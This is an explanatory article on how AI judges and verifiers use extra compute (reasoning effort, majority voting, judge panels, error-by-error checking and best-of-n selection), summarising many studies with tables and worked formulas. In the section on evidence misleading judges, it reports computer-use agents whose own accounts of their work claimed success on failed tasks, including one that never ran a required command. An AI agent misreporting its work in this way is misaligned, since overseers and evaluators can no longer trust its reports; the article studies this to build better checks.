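Many reasoning models have an effort setting. Pandit and colleagues varied it for models judging their expert-marked olympiad solution steps. Their score for this task also balances the verdicts on correct and wrong steps, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero. Between low and high effort, gpt-oss-120B's score rose from 61.46 to 74.64, gpt-oss-20B's rose from 59.69 to 70.93, and GPT-5's improved by 12.3%, to 85.83.

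These large gains come from difficult proofs for which the judges had no reference solution. *Reasoning Is Not Free* covers a wider range of tasks. Three small Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) chose the better of two replies, with reasoning turned on or off. Maths and coding showed the largest gains relative to the extra computation. Accuracy improved little on safety and knowledge questions, and fell on some of them. In the individual cases the paper examines, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something such as an intermediate result. It was unnecessary when the better reply was obvious, and it made the judgment worse when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

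*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports similar comparisons, with figures for each category. Its judges were also small Qwen3 models, and each pair of replies was judged in both orders. The table gives the results for the largest judge, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Category | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Computation relative to no reasoning |
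|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5 times |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

Ordinary chat had little room for improvement, so the small gain there doesn't show that reasoning is useless for it. Reasoning helped almost as much on the harder chat comparisons, where replies differ only subtly, as it did in maths and code, so the benefit isn't limited to technical subjects.

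Reasoning also made the verdicts harder to sway. Jayarao and colleagues changed details that should not matter and measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict. With reasoning, consistency rose from 83% to 91% when they swapped the order of the replies, from 87% to 92% when they added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one reply, and from 74% to 83% when they padded the worse reply. In three of the breakdowns by category, reasoning made the judge slightly less consistent. The largest drop, from 86% to 84%, came on the harder chat comparisons when the judge was told which system or person had supposedly written a reply. A judge can consistently repeat a wrong verdict, but here accuracy rose too.

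### Stronger judges and smaller gains

Most of these judges are small or, by late 2026, old. Experiments with stronger models have usually found smaller effects. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 records of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. At least three people had checked whether each agent completed its task. AI judges read the agent's actions and stated reasoning, saw its last five screenshots, and judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers then reran five of the judges at other effort settings.

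| Judge | Change in effort | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No reasoning to reasoning | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No reasoning to reasoning | 0.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Extra high to maximum | 0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extra high to maximum | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium to extra high | 1.4 points |

Sun and colleagues conclude from the first four rows that gains shrink as judges get stronger, but the changes in effort were not equal across those rows. The Qwen judges went from no reasoning to some, while the Claude judges were already reasoning at length. GPT-5.5 was among the most accurate judges in the study, yet it gained more than either Claude model when its effort rose by two levels. Only the two Qwen judges can be compared like for like, and the stronger one did gain less.

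Chance could also account for much of the gain in the stronger judges. Sun and colleagues found that rerunning the same judge, with some randomness in its output, flips 6% to 9% of its verdicts. If a change in effort flipped 6% of the 1,019 verdicts at random, accuracy would typically move up or down by about 0.8 points. The two Claude judges gained less than that. But all five judges improved, so chance alone is less likely to explain the whole set of gains.

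Most of the benefit may also come from the first few reasoning tokens. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that estimated how close an agent was to its goal after each action. Turning reasoning on reduced Qwen3-14B's error from 0.424 to 0.349, where zero is perfect. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium reduced its error only from 0.324 to 0.322.

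*OSWorld-Pro* has the most detailed results by effort level. Its judges read the whole record of a computer task, which often includes hundreds of screenshots. They decide which subgoal each action is aimed at, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the action makes progress, and whether it completes the subgoal. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three judges. The scoring gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

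| Effort | Is the subgoal feasible? | Is it complete? | Average of all four judgements | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 | $189 |
| Low | 65.9 | 86.8 | 78.4 | $193 |
| High | 65.8 | 93.3 | 81.5 | $206 |
| Maximum | 61.9 | 94.3 | 82.0 | $250 |
| Human annotator | 91.6 | 97.6 | 95.4 | – |

Most of the improvement is in judging completion, and most of that gain appears at low effort. Going from high to maximum effort more than doubles the output tokens and adds half a point to the average. Judgments of feasibility get worse with more reasoning. People called 15.3% of subgoals infeasible, while Sol called 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. People also agreed less with each other about feasibility than about which subgoal an action was aimed at. Feasibility can be hard to judge from a finished record because a menu option may be hidden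 in a submenu that the judge cannot open.

Stronger judges did not consistently gain less from more reasoning in these results. Between no reasoning and maximum effort, the average score rose by 7.2 points for Sol, 3.7 for the mid-sized Terra and 4.7 for the small Luna. Sol gained the most because it was unusually bad at judging completion without reasoning. Terra scored below its no-reasoning level at low, medium and high effort, and above it only at the two highest settings. How much a judge gains depends on what it gets wrong at the lower setting, which can be predicted only roughly from its general strength.

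In some recent experiments, more reasoning effort made almost no difference to accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort was the most accurate judge that Naik and colleagues tested on olympiad proofs, averaging 87.7% across correct and incorrect proofs. It was no more accurate at high effort, although higher effort made every judge more consistent from run to run. Low effort can still involve a lot of reasoning. It meant about 2,400 tokens per proof in Grayzel's study, where more effort did not help the same model either.

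*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive recent models on 5,003 judgements, each applying one criterion to one piece of text, such as a chemistry answer, medical advice, a learner's essay or chatbot dialogue. It compared high reasoning effort with each model's default, which was roughly medium for two models and probably close to high for the third. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 27 comparisons and fell in 15. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only statistically significant change was a gain of 2.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the essays. No model's overall accuracy changed by more than half a point, while high effort cost 25% to 108% more than medium.

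Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models to mark answers to 600 very difficult exam questions. Switching between low and medium reasoning effort changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points and flipped 2% of verdicts. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, which left little room for improvement. The test may also understate the effect of effort, because the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of their judge set-ups agreed. If nearly all the judges made the same error at low effort, that error would have counted as the correct verdict, and a judge that avoided it at medium effort would have been marked wrong.

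### What reasoning needs to work on

A common explanation for this mixed record is that reasoning helps when a verdict breaks into checkable steps and the judge has the skill to check each one. The differences between subjects broadly support the first part. A judge can recalculate a line of algebra or trace a program with particular inputs, but it cannot recall a fact it never learned or deduce how a company wants its chatbot to refuse a dangerous request. The gains on difficult chat comparisons also fit if the judge uses its reasoning to check each reply against the details of the request, although Jayarao and colleagues did not test whether this caused the gains.

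There is strong evidence that longer reasoning doesn't make up for a judge's lack of skill. Pandit and colleagues ran every reasoning model in their main comparison at its highest effort setting, and the weaker ones still marked almost every step as correct. Judges that were better at solving hard maths problems generally ranked higher. In one case, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a proof step that made a general claim but established it for only one input, and it didn't mention the gap, which human experts had spotted. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, the smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 52% to 70% accuracy in maths and code but stayed below the 50% expected from guessing on difficult chat comparisons.

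A skilled judge can still miss errors if it doesn't apply its skill in the right place. Naik and colleagues looked at flawed proofs that gpt-oss-120B had accepted. In some cases the judge repeated the faulty argument and approved it. In others it supplied a missing justification itself and passed the proof as if it had been complete. More reasoning of this kind produces a longer defence of the same mistake. The researchers then used another AI system to search for prompts that would direct the judge's attention elsewhere. One prompt had the judge try to repair the proof and reject it if it needed substantial repairs. The strictest single prompt found 108 of 140 known errors, while a set of 12 found all but a few. The model could therefore recognise nearly all the errors, but not with any single prompt. However, some of the prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs.

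More reasoning may not improve a judge's verdicts even when the work has checkable steps and the judge has the skill to check them. Olympiad proofs have checkable steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly has much of the necessary skill, but it judged them no better with more effort. It had probably already done most of the useful checking at low effort. The explanation must therefore also require that the judge leaves useful checks undone when it reasons less.

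A reference answer can save a judge much of the work. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges the correct answer to each exam question, so the judges only had to decide whether two answers matched. Solving such a question might take thousands of tokens, but comparing two short answers takes very few. Comparing a proof with a reference solution is harder, because a correct proof may use a completely different approach. Grayzel's judges had reference solutions, and gpt-oss-120B still improved with more reasoning effort. With those references, the cheap judges matched the accuracy of frontier models, and Grayzel suggests that the references saved the judges some of the work.

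Judges can also check carefully against the wrong standard. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a "decision model" called Jev, which returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no reasoning. They expected it to make different mistakes from judges that reason. But on the tasks with graded scales, the reasoning judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of its most confident errors. If the errors were independent, about half would have matched. On the learners' essays, Jev and the reasoning judges all gave lower marks than the human raters, by 0.8 to 1.3 levels on average. If a judge is too strict about what counts as a good essay, more reasoning will make it apply that standard more thoroughly. The human labels are also uncertain, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

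The evidence can mislead a judge too. In Sun and colleagues' study, every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as a success. Removing the agent's text from the record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judge saw had little effect, so the judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. In one failed task, the agent never ran a required command, but its description of its work outweighed the missing output on the screen. If a judge treats such a description as fact, even long reasoning will be based on it.

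### Training a judge to reason

Developers can also train a model specifically to reason about verdicts. Sun and colleagues did this with OS-Shepherd, a family of judges for computer-using agents. They had several strong judges assess a large collection of agent records and kept the records on which nearly all the judges agreed. They then trained smaller models on about 97,000 examples to imitate the judges' written reasoning and verdicts.

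The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 records, mostly failed tasks that looked like successes. The model wrote eight separate judgements of each record. A correct verdict in the required format earned a reward of 1, a wrong verdict in the right format earned 0.1, and a badly formatted reply earned 0. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so the model could earn the full reward for a correct verdict with a poor explanation.

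The 9-billion-parameter version scored 86.1% on the full benchmark, against 76.7% for the model it started from, and 60.2% on a set of 284 especially deceptive records, against 39.4%. Training taught the model what to check and how to do so briefly. Even though the second stage limited replies to 512 tokens, these gains are far larger than any judge in the study got from a higher effort setting.

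Part of the improvement on the deceptive records came from the judge becoming stricter. About 70% of those tasks had failed, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 70%. The researchers report that the first stage of training produced most of the gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the kind of errors the judge made, so that it caught more failed tasks but also rejected more successful ones. The training labels came from other AI judges, so any mistake they all shared would have passed into OS-Shepherd.

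### Spending reasoning where it pays

The safest way to choose an effort setting is to test several on the same sample of outputs, check the verdicts against an answer key, and compare the true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates. The sample has to be large because, if two settings disagree on 8% of 1,000 verdicts, chance alone can easily produce a 1.5-percentage-point difference in accuracy. Results for one kind of judgement also don't apply to another, as the feasibility scores in *OSWorld-Pro* show.

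It makes sense to give a judge any information it lacks before adding more reasoning. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, a written checklist for judging safety raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's score from 84.2% to 95.3% without any reasoning, using about 1.3 times the original computation. Reasoning without the checklist reached only 87.7% and used more computation. The checklist described what a proper refusal contains and included a warning against refusing harmless requests, which the judge could not have worked out by reasoning. In maths and code, a checklist added only 1.5 points, while reasoning added 19.

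When a judge handles a mixture of tasks, a router can decide which ones get reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* trains a router to make as many verdicts correct as possible within a fixed average amount of computation. In effect, the router turns reasoning on when the expected gain in accuracy is large enough to justify the extra tokens.

Jayarao and colleagues' figures show how much this can save. Suppose a company needs 1,000 verdicts, 200 on maths and code and 800 on ordinary chat, and each costs one unit without reasoning.

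| Where the judge reasons | Extra cost | Extra correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| Maths and code only | 290 units | 38 |
| Everywhere | 666 units | 46 |

Reasoning takes about 8 units for each additional correct verdict on maths and code, and nearly 50 on ordinary chat. Reasoning about chat is therefore worthwhile only if a mistake there would be serious.

A router can perform worse when the mix of tasks changes. If maths and code grew from 200 verdicts to 500, the router in this example would use 725 extra units instead of 290. To guard against such changes, *Reasoning Is Not Free* trains its router for the worst case among task mixtures similar to the one it has seen. The method gives more weight to examples the router gets wrong when estimating accuracy, and to examples that use more computation when estimating computation use. The paper reports that its router achieved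 better accuracy for the computation it used than other routers did when the mix of tasks changed.

How much reasoning raises the cost of a verdict also depends on the length of the input. In *OSWorld-Pro*, each task required about 145,000 input tokens, so raising Sol from no reasoning to maximum effort increased the cost by only 32%. The small judge Luna scored 75.7 at maximum effort, slightly above Sol's 74.8 without reasoning, and cost $15 instead of $189. With short inputs, reasoning makes up most of the cost. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, high effort doubled the cost of Gemini 3.8 Flash and left its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

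## Repeated verdicts on the same output

A developer can also use a judge's compute budget for several short verdicts instead of one long one. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same judge with the same prompt will write different reasoning each time and sometimes reach a different verdict. The developer can ask it nine times and use the majority verdict. The calls can run at the same time, so a vote takes little longer than a single verdict, but it costs about nine times as much.

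### Why a vote should help

The standard argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

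If a judge is right 80% of the time and a developer asks it three times, the majority is right when all three verdicts are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Taking the majority of three votes therefore raises accuracy from 80% to about 90%, and nine votes would raise it to 98%. But voting makes a judge that is usually wrong even less accurate. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority of three votes is right only 35% of the time, and the majority of a very large number of votes is almost always wrong.

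Errors are independent if one wrong verdict doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. Nine calls to the same judge are unlikely to meet this condition, because the judge has the same training and reads the same prompt and output each time. If it overlooks a missing case in a proof once, it will probably overlook it again.

### A separate chance for each output

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) allows for this by giving each output its own probability, q, of being accepted on a single call, and by treating repeated calls on the same output as independent. A sound, simple answer might have a q of 0.99, and a wrong answer with a convincing argument might have a q of 0.9. With enough votes, the majority almost always accepts outputs with a q above one half and rejects those with a q below it. Voting therefore removes random variation from a judge's verdicts, but it doesn't correct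 errors the judge makes on most calls, such as accepting the wrong answer in this example.

The table compares two hypothetical judges that both accept 36.7% of wrong answers in a single call. The first accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. The second has a blind spot covering a third of wrong answers. It accepts those 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time.

| Number of votes | Wrong answers accepted, same q for all | Wrong answers accepted, with a blind spot |
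|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| 9 | 20.1% | 33.4% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 33.3% |

One verdict per answer is not enough to distinguish these judges. Voting nine times on each answer nearly halves the first judge's false acceptances but barely changes the second's. The second judge's false acceptance rate cannot fall below one third, however many votes it casts.

Real judges seem to reach fairly consistent verdicts on most outputs. When Sun and colleagues reran their judges, only 6% to 9% of verdicts flipped, so even a vote over unlimited runs could on average change no more than about that share, and some of the changes would be for the worse. The judges' overall accuracy stayed stable from run to run, so roughly as many verdicts flipped from right to wrong as from wrong to right. These flips still matter to a developer who trains a model on the verdicts, because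 the model learns from each verdict separately.

### When voting makes acceptance less reliable

A developer who keeps only the accepted answers wants to know how many of them are right. If p is the share of all candidate answers that are right, T the true-acceptance rate and F the false-acceptance rate, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Iyengar shows from this formula that voting lowers the share if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. With k votes, this happens when F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

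When voting raises the false-acceptance rate, the share of accepted answers that are right can either fall or rise, as two of Iyengar's examples show. In both, 40% of the candidates are right. On a single verdict, the judge has a 0.75 chance of accepting each of 60% of the wrong candidates and a 0.05 chance of accepting each of the others, so unlimited voting raises the false-acceptance rate from 47% to 60%. In the first example, the judge always accepts 90% of the right answers and always rejects the other 10%. Voting cannot change those verdicts, so the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%. In the second, the judge has a 0.6 chance of accepting each right answer on a single verdict, so voting raises the true-acceptance rate from 60% to 100%, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 46% to 53%.

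Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, now an old model, to the 500 maths problems in MATH-500. Eight AI judges had assessed each answer, and each "call" used one of the eight, picked at random. The votes therefore measure the blind spots that different judges share, which may differ from the blind spots of one judge asked repeatedly.

Using the majority verdict of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The relative increase was about 3% for right answers and 5% for wrong ones, which meets the condition for harm. If half of the candidates were right, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 64.7% to 64.1%.

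Nine calls did slightly worse than one. On individual problems, Iyengar found that nine calls lowered the share in 61% of cases but left the average almost unchanged. Voting didn't help because many of the mistakes were convincing: a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

Nine calls did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%. The average share of accepted answers that were right rose from 56.9% to 63.8%, and it improved on 86% of questions. The judges' mistakes on these questions were evidently less widely shared, so a majority vote often corrected them.

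A developer can find out which case applies by collecting repeated verdicts on a sample of answers that can be checked against an answer key. Averaging the acceptance rates over all questions can be misleading because judges' error rates vary with question difficulty. When verdicts were used to pick one of many answers on GPQA, Iyengar's forecast from averaged rates overstated the benefit of nine votes about twofold. A forecast that kept the votes for each sample question separate came within 0.2 percentage points of the actual result.

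### Panels of different judges

Adding judges from other companies did little to correct for one judge's blind spots in Sun and colleagues' study. The three most accurate judges, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each scored about 90%. If their errors were independent, a majority of the three would be right about 97% of the time. But a vote of the three beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point and cost several times as much.

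Sun and colleagues found that the judges tended to go wrong on the same difficult records. The small gain from voting is better evidence of these shared errors than the judges' frequent agreement, because good judges also agree when they are right.

For 99% of the records, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the right verdict is almost always available but a vote cannot identify it. However, because there are only two possible verdicts, a pool can reach a high figure without assessing the records at all. If one judge accepted every record and another rejected every record, the figure would be 100%.

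Rao and Callison-Burch also found little benefit from panels. They took the median rating from three AI judges that reason and the decision model Jev, which does not. Such a jury did not significantly beat its most accurate member in any of their test conditions. They repeated the analysis with a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. On Decider's most confident errors, the reasoning judges gave the same wrong answer as Decider in 86.5% of their verdicts. Independent errors would have matched about 48% of the time.

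Unclear items may explain part of this overlap. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on tasks with several human raters, 62 were on items the raters had disagreed about.

Agreement can be more useful for deciding which verdicts to discard. To train their own judge, OS-Shepherd, Sun and colleagues kept only near-unanimous verdicts, which removed about 15% of the records.

### Conflicting results in mathematics

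Experiments on mathematical solutions have produced conflicting results on whether asking the same judge again helps. Kim and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench by comparing one verdict with the majority of eight, both for whole solutions and for steps checked separately. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Judge | Whole solution, one verdict | Whole solution, eight votes | Each step, one verdict | Each step, eight votes |
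|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Voting raised every judge's average score. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early release of QwQ-32B, gained more than 20 points from votes on the whole solution. With votes on each step, it matched QwQ-32B, which suggests that many of its original errors were random. However, eight votes on each step take about 60 calls per solution, and they raised QwQ-32B's score by only 2.7 points compared with checking each step once.

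Pandit and colleagues found no such benefit on Hard2Verify, their set of expert-marked olympiad solutions. They collected 32 sets of verdicts from gpt-oss-20B at low reasoning effort, drew between 4 and 16 of them at a time, and took the majority verdict on each step. The score stayed close to the 59.69 of a single low-effort run, whereas high effort had raised it by 11 points. They suggest that a judge has to work through a proof in order, so thinking more about each step helps more than combining several low-effort verdicts. But voting helped on ProcessBench, where solutions also have to be read in order.

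The two tests differ in difficulty, but that alone doesn't explain their conflicting results. Hard2Verify consists of frontier models' attempts at recent olympiad problems, most of which require an open-ended argument instead of a short answer. Subtle errors in these attempts might fool a judge every time. Within ProcessBench, though, all four judges gained more from voting on the hardest set of problems than on the easiest. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, got slightly worse on the easiest set, falling from 83.9 to 82.2.

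The form of the verdict may matter more. On ProcessBench the judge names a step, so its wrong guesses can scatter across the solution. Suppose it names the right step 40% of the time and each of six other steps 10% of the time. The right step will win a large vote even though the judge is usually wrong. On Hard2Verify the judge marks each step as correct or wrong, so all its mistakes about a step are identical. If it marks a step correctly only 40% of the time, the wrong mark will win a large vote.

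The effect of voting also depends on how accurate the judge's single verdicts are. If gpt-oss-20B at low effort accepted 95% of the correct steps, its score implies that it accepted about 56% of the wrong ones. It would then accept many wrong steps more than half the time (q above one half), and a majority vote would make it even more likely to accept them. Kim and colleagues' judges reasoned at length before each verdict, so they may have noticed more of the errors at least some of the time.

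A later experiment on the Hard2Verify solutions shows that repeated verdicts can help there under a different voting rule. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the larger gpt-oss-120b judge each whole solution 16 times. They set the number of rejections needed to fail a solution so that no more than 5% of correct solutions would fail, rather than following the majority. The judge accepted 45.6% of the flawed solutions with a single verdict and 30.8% with 16. The judge and the unit it judged also differed from those in Pandit and colleagues' experiment, so the voting rule may not account for the whole difference in results.

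### Using the spread of votes

A majority vote treats a narrow split the same as a unanimous verdict. The margin can be useful because it estimates q, which might be, for example, 0.6 for a wrong answer and 0.95 for a right one.

| Rule | Chance of accepting the wrong answer | Chance of accepting the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 60% | 95% |
| At least 9 of 16 votes accept | 72% | Nearly 100% |
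| At least 14 of 16 votes accept | 2% | 96% |

The majority rule makes the false acceptance more likely, while the stricter rule almost eliminates it without losing any right answers. If the wrong answer also had a q of 0.95, no threshold could separate it from the right answer.

The best threshold depends on the judge. Nie and colleagues tested a rule that rejects a solution if any of its 16 verdicts is negative. For GPT-5-mini on the Hard2Verify solutions, this rule worked as well as the tuned threshold and accepted only 17.1% of flawed solutions. For gpt-oss-120b, the same rule nearly always rejected more than 5% of correct solutions.

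A developer therefore needs labelled examples to set the threshold. Nie and colleagues chose their threshold using the same solutions they used to measure performance, so one fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. They tried up to 64 votes, and most of the benefit came within the first few dozen. Further votes make the estimate of q more precise but don't change q itself.

*Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has a judge compare the same two outputs repeatedly, each time voting for one of them or for a tie. The method counts the votes and uses a small labelled set to learn which verdict each pattern of votes usually indicates. For example, if people mostly rated two translations as equally good when the judge's votes split five to four, the method could return a tie where a majority vote would name a winner. It gave more reliable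 verdicts than standard voting on tests of machine translation and reward models.

### Checking one proposed error at a time

Counting votes differently cannot help much with an error that the judge rarely detects. Nie and colleagues' own method, OSVerify, therefore gives the judge a narrower question. A model first reads the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, with the full text in view throughout, and lists anything that might invalidate the argument. Many of these suspected errors are false or trivial, so a second stage checks each one separately, producing 16 verdicts on whether it is real and serious. The solution fails if enough of the 16 verdicts confirm any single error.

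The method assumes that checking a named error is easier than finding one. On a set of research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b's votes on whole solutions ranked a random flawed solution as more suspect than a random sound one 68% of the time. The equivalent figure for its votes on named errors was 90%.

For gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify accepted far fewer flawed solutions than voting did when both methods could reject at most 5% of correct solutions.

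| Solutions | Flawed solutions accepted, 16 votes | Flawed solutions accepted, OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam university competition | 61.6% | 29.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 30.8% | 15.3% |
| Research-level proofs | 64.1% | 42.0% |

OSVerify makes more calls per solution than voting, but the extra computation doesn't explain its advantage. When both methods could use about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, voting accepted 58.6% of the flawed solutions and OSVerify accepted 13.8%.

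Repeated verdicts remain useful inside OSVerify because a long list of suspected errors creates many chances for a false alarm. On the research-level proofs, Nie and colleagues also tested a setting in which no correct solution could be rejected. In that setting, raising the number of verdicts on each suspected error from 10 to 30 cut false acceptances from 61.3% to 43.5%. Voting helps here because it reduces random errors on a question that the judge can usually answer.

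Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with frontier models on new research. It found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake.

OSVerify can reject a solution only for an error its search finds. On Hard2Verify, the checking stage already confirmed a serious error in nearly all the flawed solutions where the search had found one. Training the checker further did not help there, because in most of the remaining false acceptances the search had missed the error.

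## Choosing the best of many answers with an imperfect verifier

Best-of-n selection spreads the budget over many outputs, whereas a vote uses it all on one. A model writes n candidate answers to a problem, a verifier judges each one, and the system submits the one judged best. This works only if at least one candidate is right and the verifier picks a right one.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 problems from MATH, a set of maths problems with short final answers. The model wrote 10,000 answers to each problem. Coverage, the chance that at least one answer is right, rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick the right answer by majority voting or with a reward model. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems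 correct. Iyengar, who reanalysed the same answers, puts majority voting at about 43%. So on more than half of the problems, the system submitted a wrong answer even though a right one was available.

Majority voting here means choosing the most common final answer among the candidates. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as the number of candidates grows, its accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on the model that writes the answers. As with repeated verdicts, a vote over many candidates picks the model's most common answer even if it is wrong. Weighting each vote by a reward model's score raises the limit, as long as right solutions score higher on average.

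Coverage grows more slowly than one would predict from a model's average success rate. If each candidate is right with probability p, coverage after n candidates is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Llama solved the average MATH problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage after ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Generating thousands more candidates produces right answers to most of these, but the verifier has to find those few right answers among thousands of wrong ones.

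### Picking at random among the accepted answers

The simplest verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar derives an exact formula for how often this succeeds. Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, t the verifier's true-acceptance rate and f its false-acceptance rate. The chance that a candidate is both right and accepted is

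a = tp

and the chance that the verifier accepts it at all, rightly or wrongly, is

s = a + f(1 − p)

If the candidates are independent, the verifier accepts at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Any accepted candidate is right with probability a/s, however many others the verifier has accepted. Multiplying the two gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

As the number of candidates n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success approaches but never exceeds a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

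Suppose that 30% of candidates are right and that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.27, s is 0.41, and the ceiling is 66%. The table compares this verifier with two others that accept right answers at the same rate but accept fewer wrong ones.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success, f = 0.2 | Success, f = 0.1 | Success, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
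| 4 | 76% | 58% | 64% | 72% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 79% | 99% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 66% | 79% | 100% |

With 16 candidates, the success rate with the original verifier is already close to its ceiling, so generating more would help little. If longer deliberation halved the verifier's false-acceptance rate, success would rise from 66% to 79%. Raising its true-acceptance rate to 100% instead would lift the ceiling only to 68%.

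With a single candidate, the same improvement does not help. The verifier can only reject the one answer available, and because it sometimes rejects a correct one, success falls from 30% to 27%. Iyengar found this effect in AI agents that fix real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The agents solved 32.5% of the issues when they submitted a single attempt unchecked, but 25.1% when they submitted it only if an AI verifier gave it a score of at least 0.5. The best policy used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

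Extra deliberation doesn't raise the ceiling if it only makes the verifier stricter. For a given p, the ceiling depends on the ratio of f to t. If deliberation halves both rates in the example, taking f to 0.1 and t to 0.45, the ceiling stays at 66%, but the system needs more candidates to approach it. The success rate with four candidates drops from 58% to 40%.

When right answers are rare, the verifier must be far better. If only 3% of candidates are right, a set of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one right answer, but the original verifier's accuracy ceiling is 12%. Halving its false-acceptance rate raises the ceiling only to 22%. To reach 90%, it could accept no more than about 3 in every 1,000 wrong answers. On problems that need thousands of tries, even a verifier with a low false-acceptance rate accepts more wrong answers than right ones, which helps explain the plateau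 on MATH.

A verifier that works well for ten candidates can be inadequate for 10,000. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most the number of candidates times the false-acceptance rate. At a false-acceptance rate of 0.1%, they reduce success by at most one percentage point with ten candidates. With 10,000, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

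Picking at random among the accepted answers lets the system stop early, because it is equivalent to checking the candidates in random order and submitting the first one the verifier accepts. On programming contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping early matched the success rate of the full procedure while using 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on problems that still had no accepted answer raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

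### Proof checkers as the limiting case

A formal proof checker has a false-acceptance rate of essentially zero. Lean, the best-known example, is a program that accepts a proof written in its own language only if every step follows fixed logical rules. It also accepts every valid proof in that language, so t is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is coverage. Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on 130 maths problems stated in Lean, where covering a problem means solving it. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of them than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt per problem.

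Running Lean for longer or a second time gives the same verdict, so the checker's strength doesn't come from deliberation. The hard work is stating the problem formally and writing the proof in a form that can be checked without judgement. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or another model has to check that the statement means what was intended.

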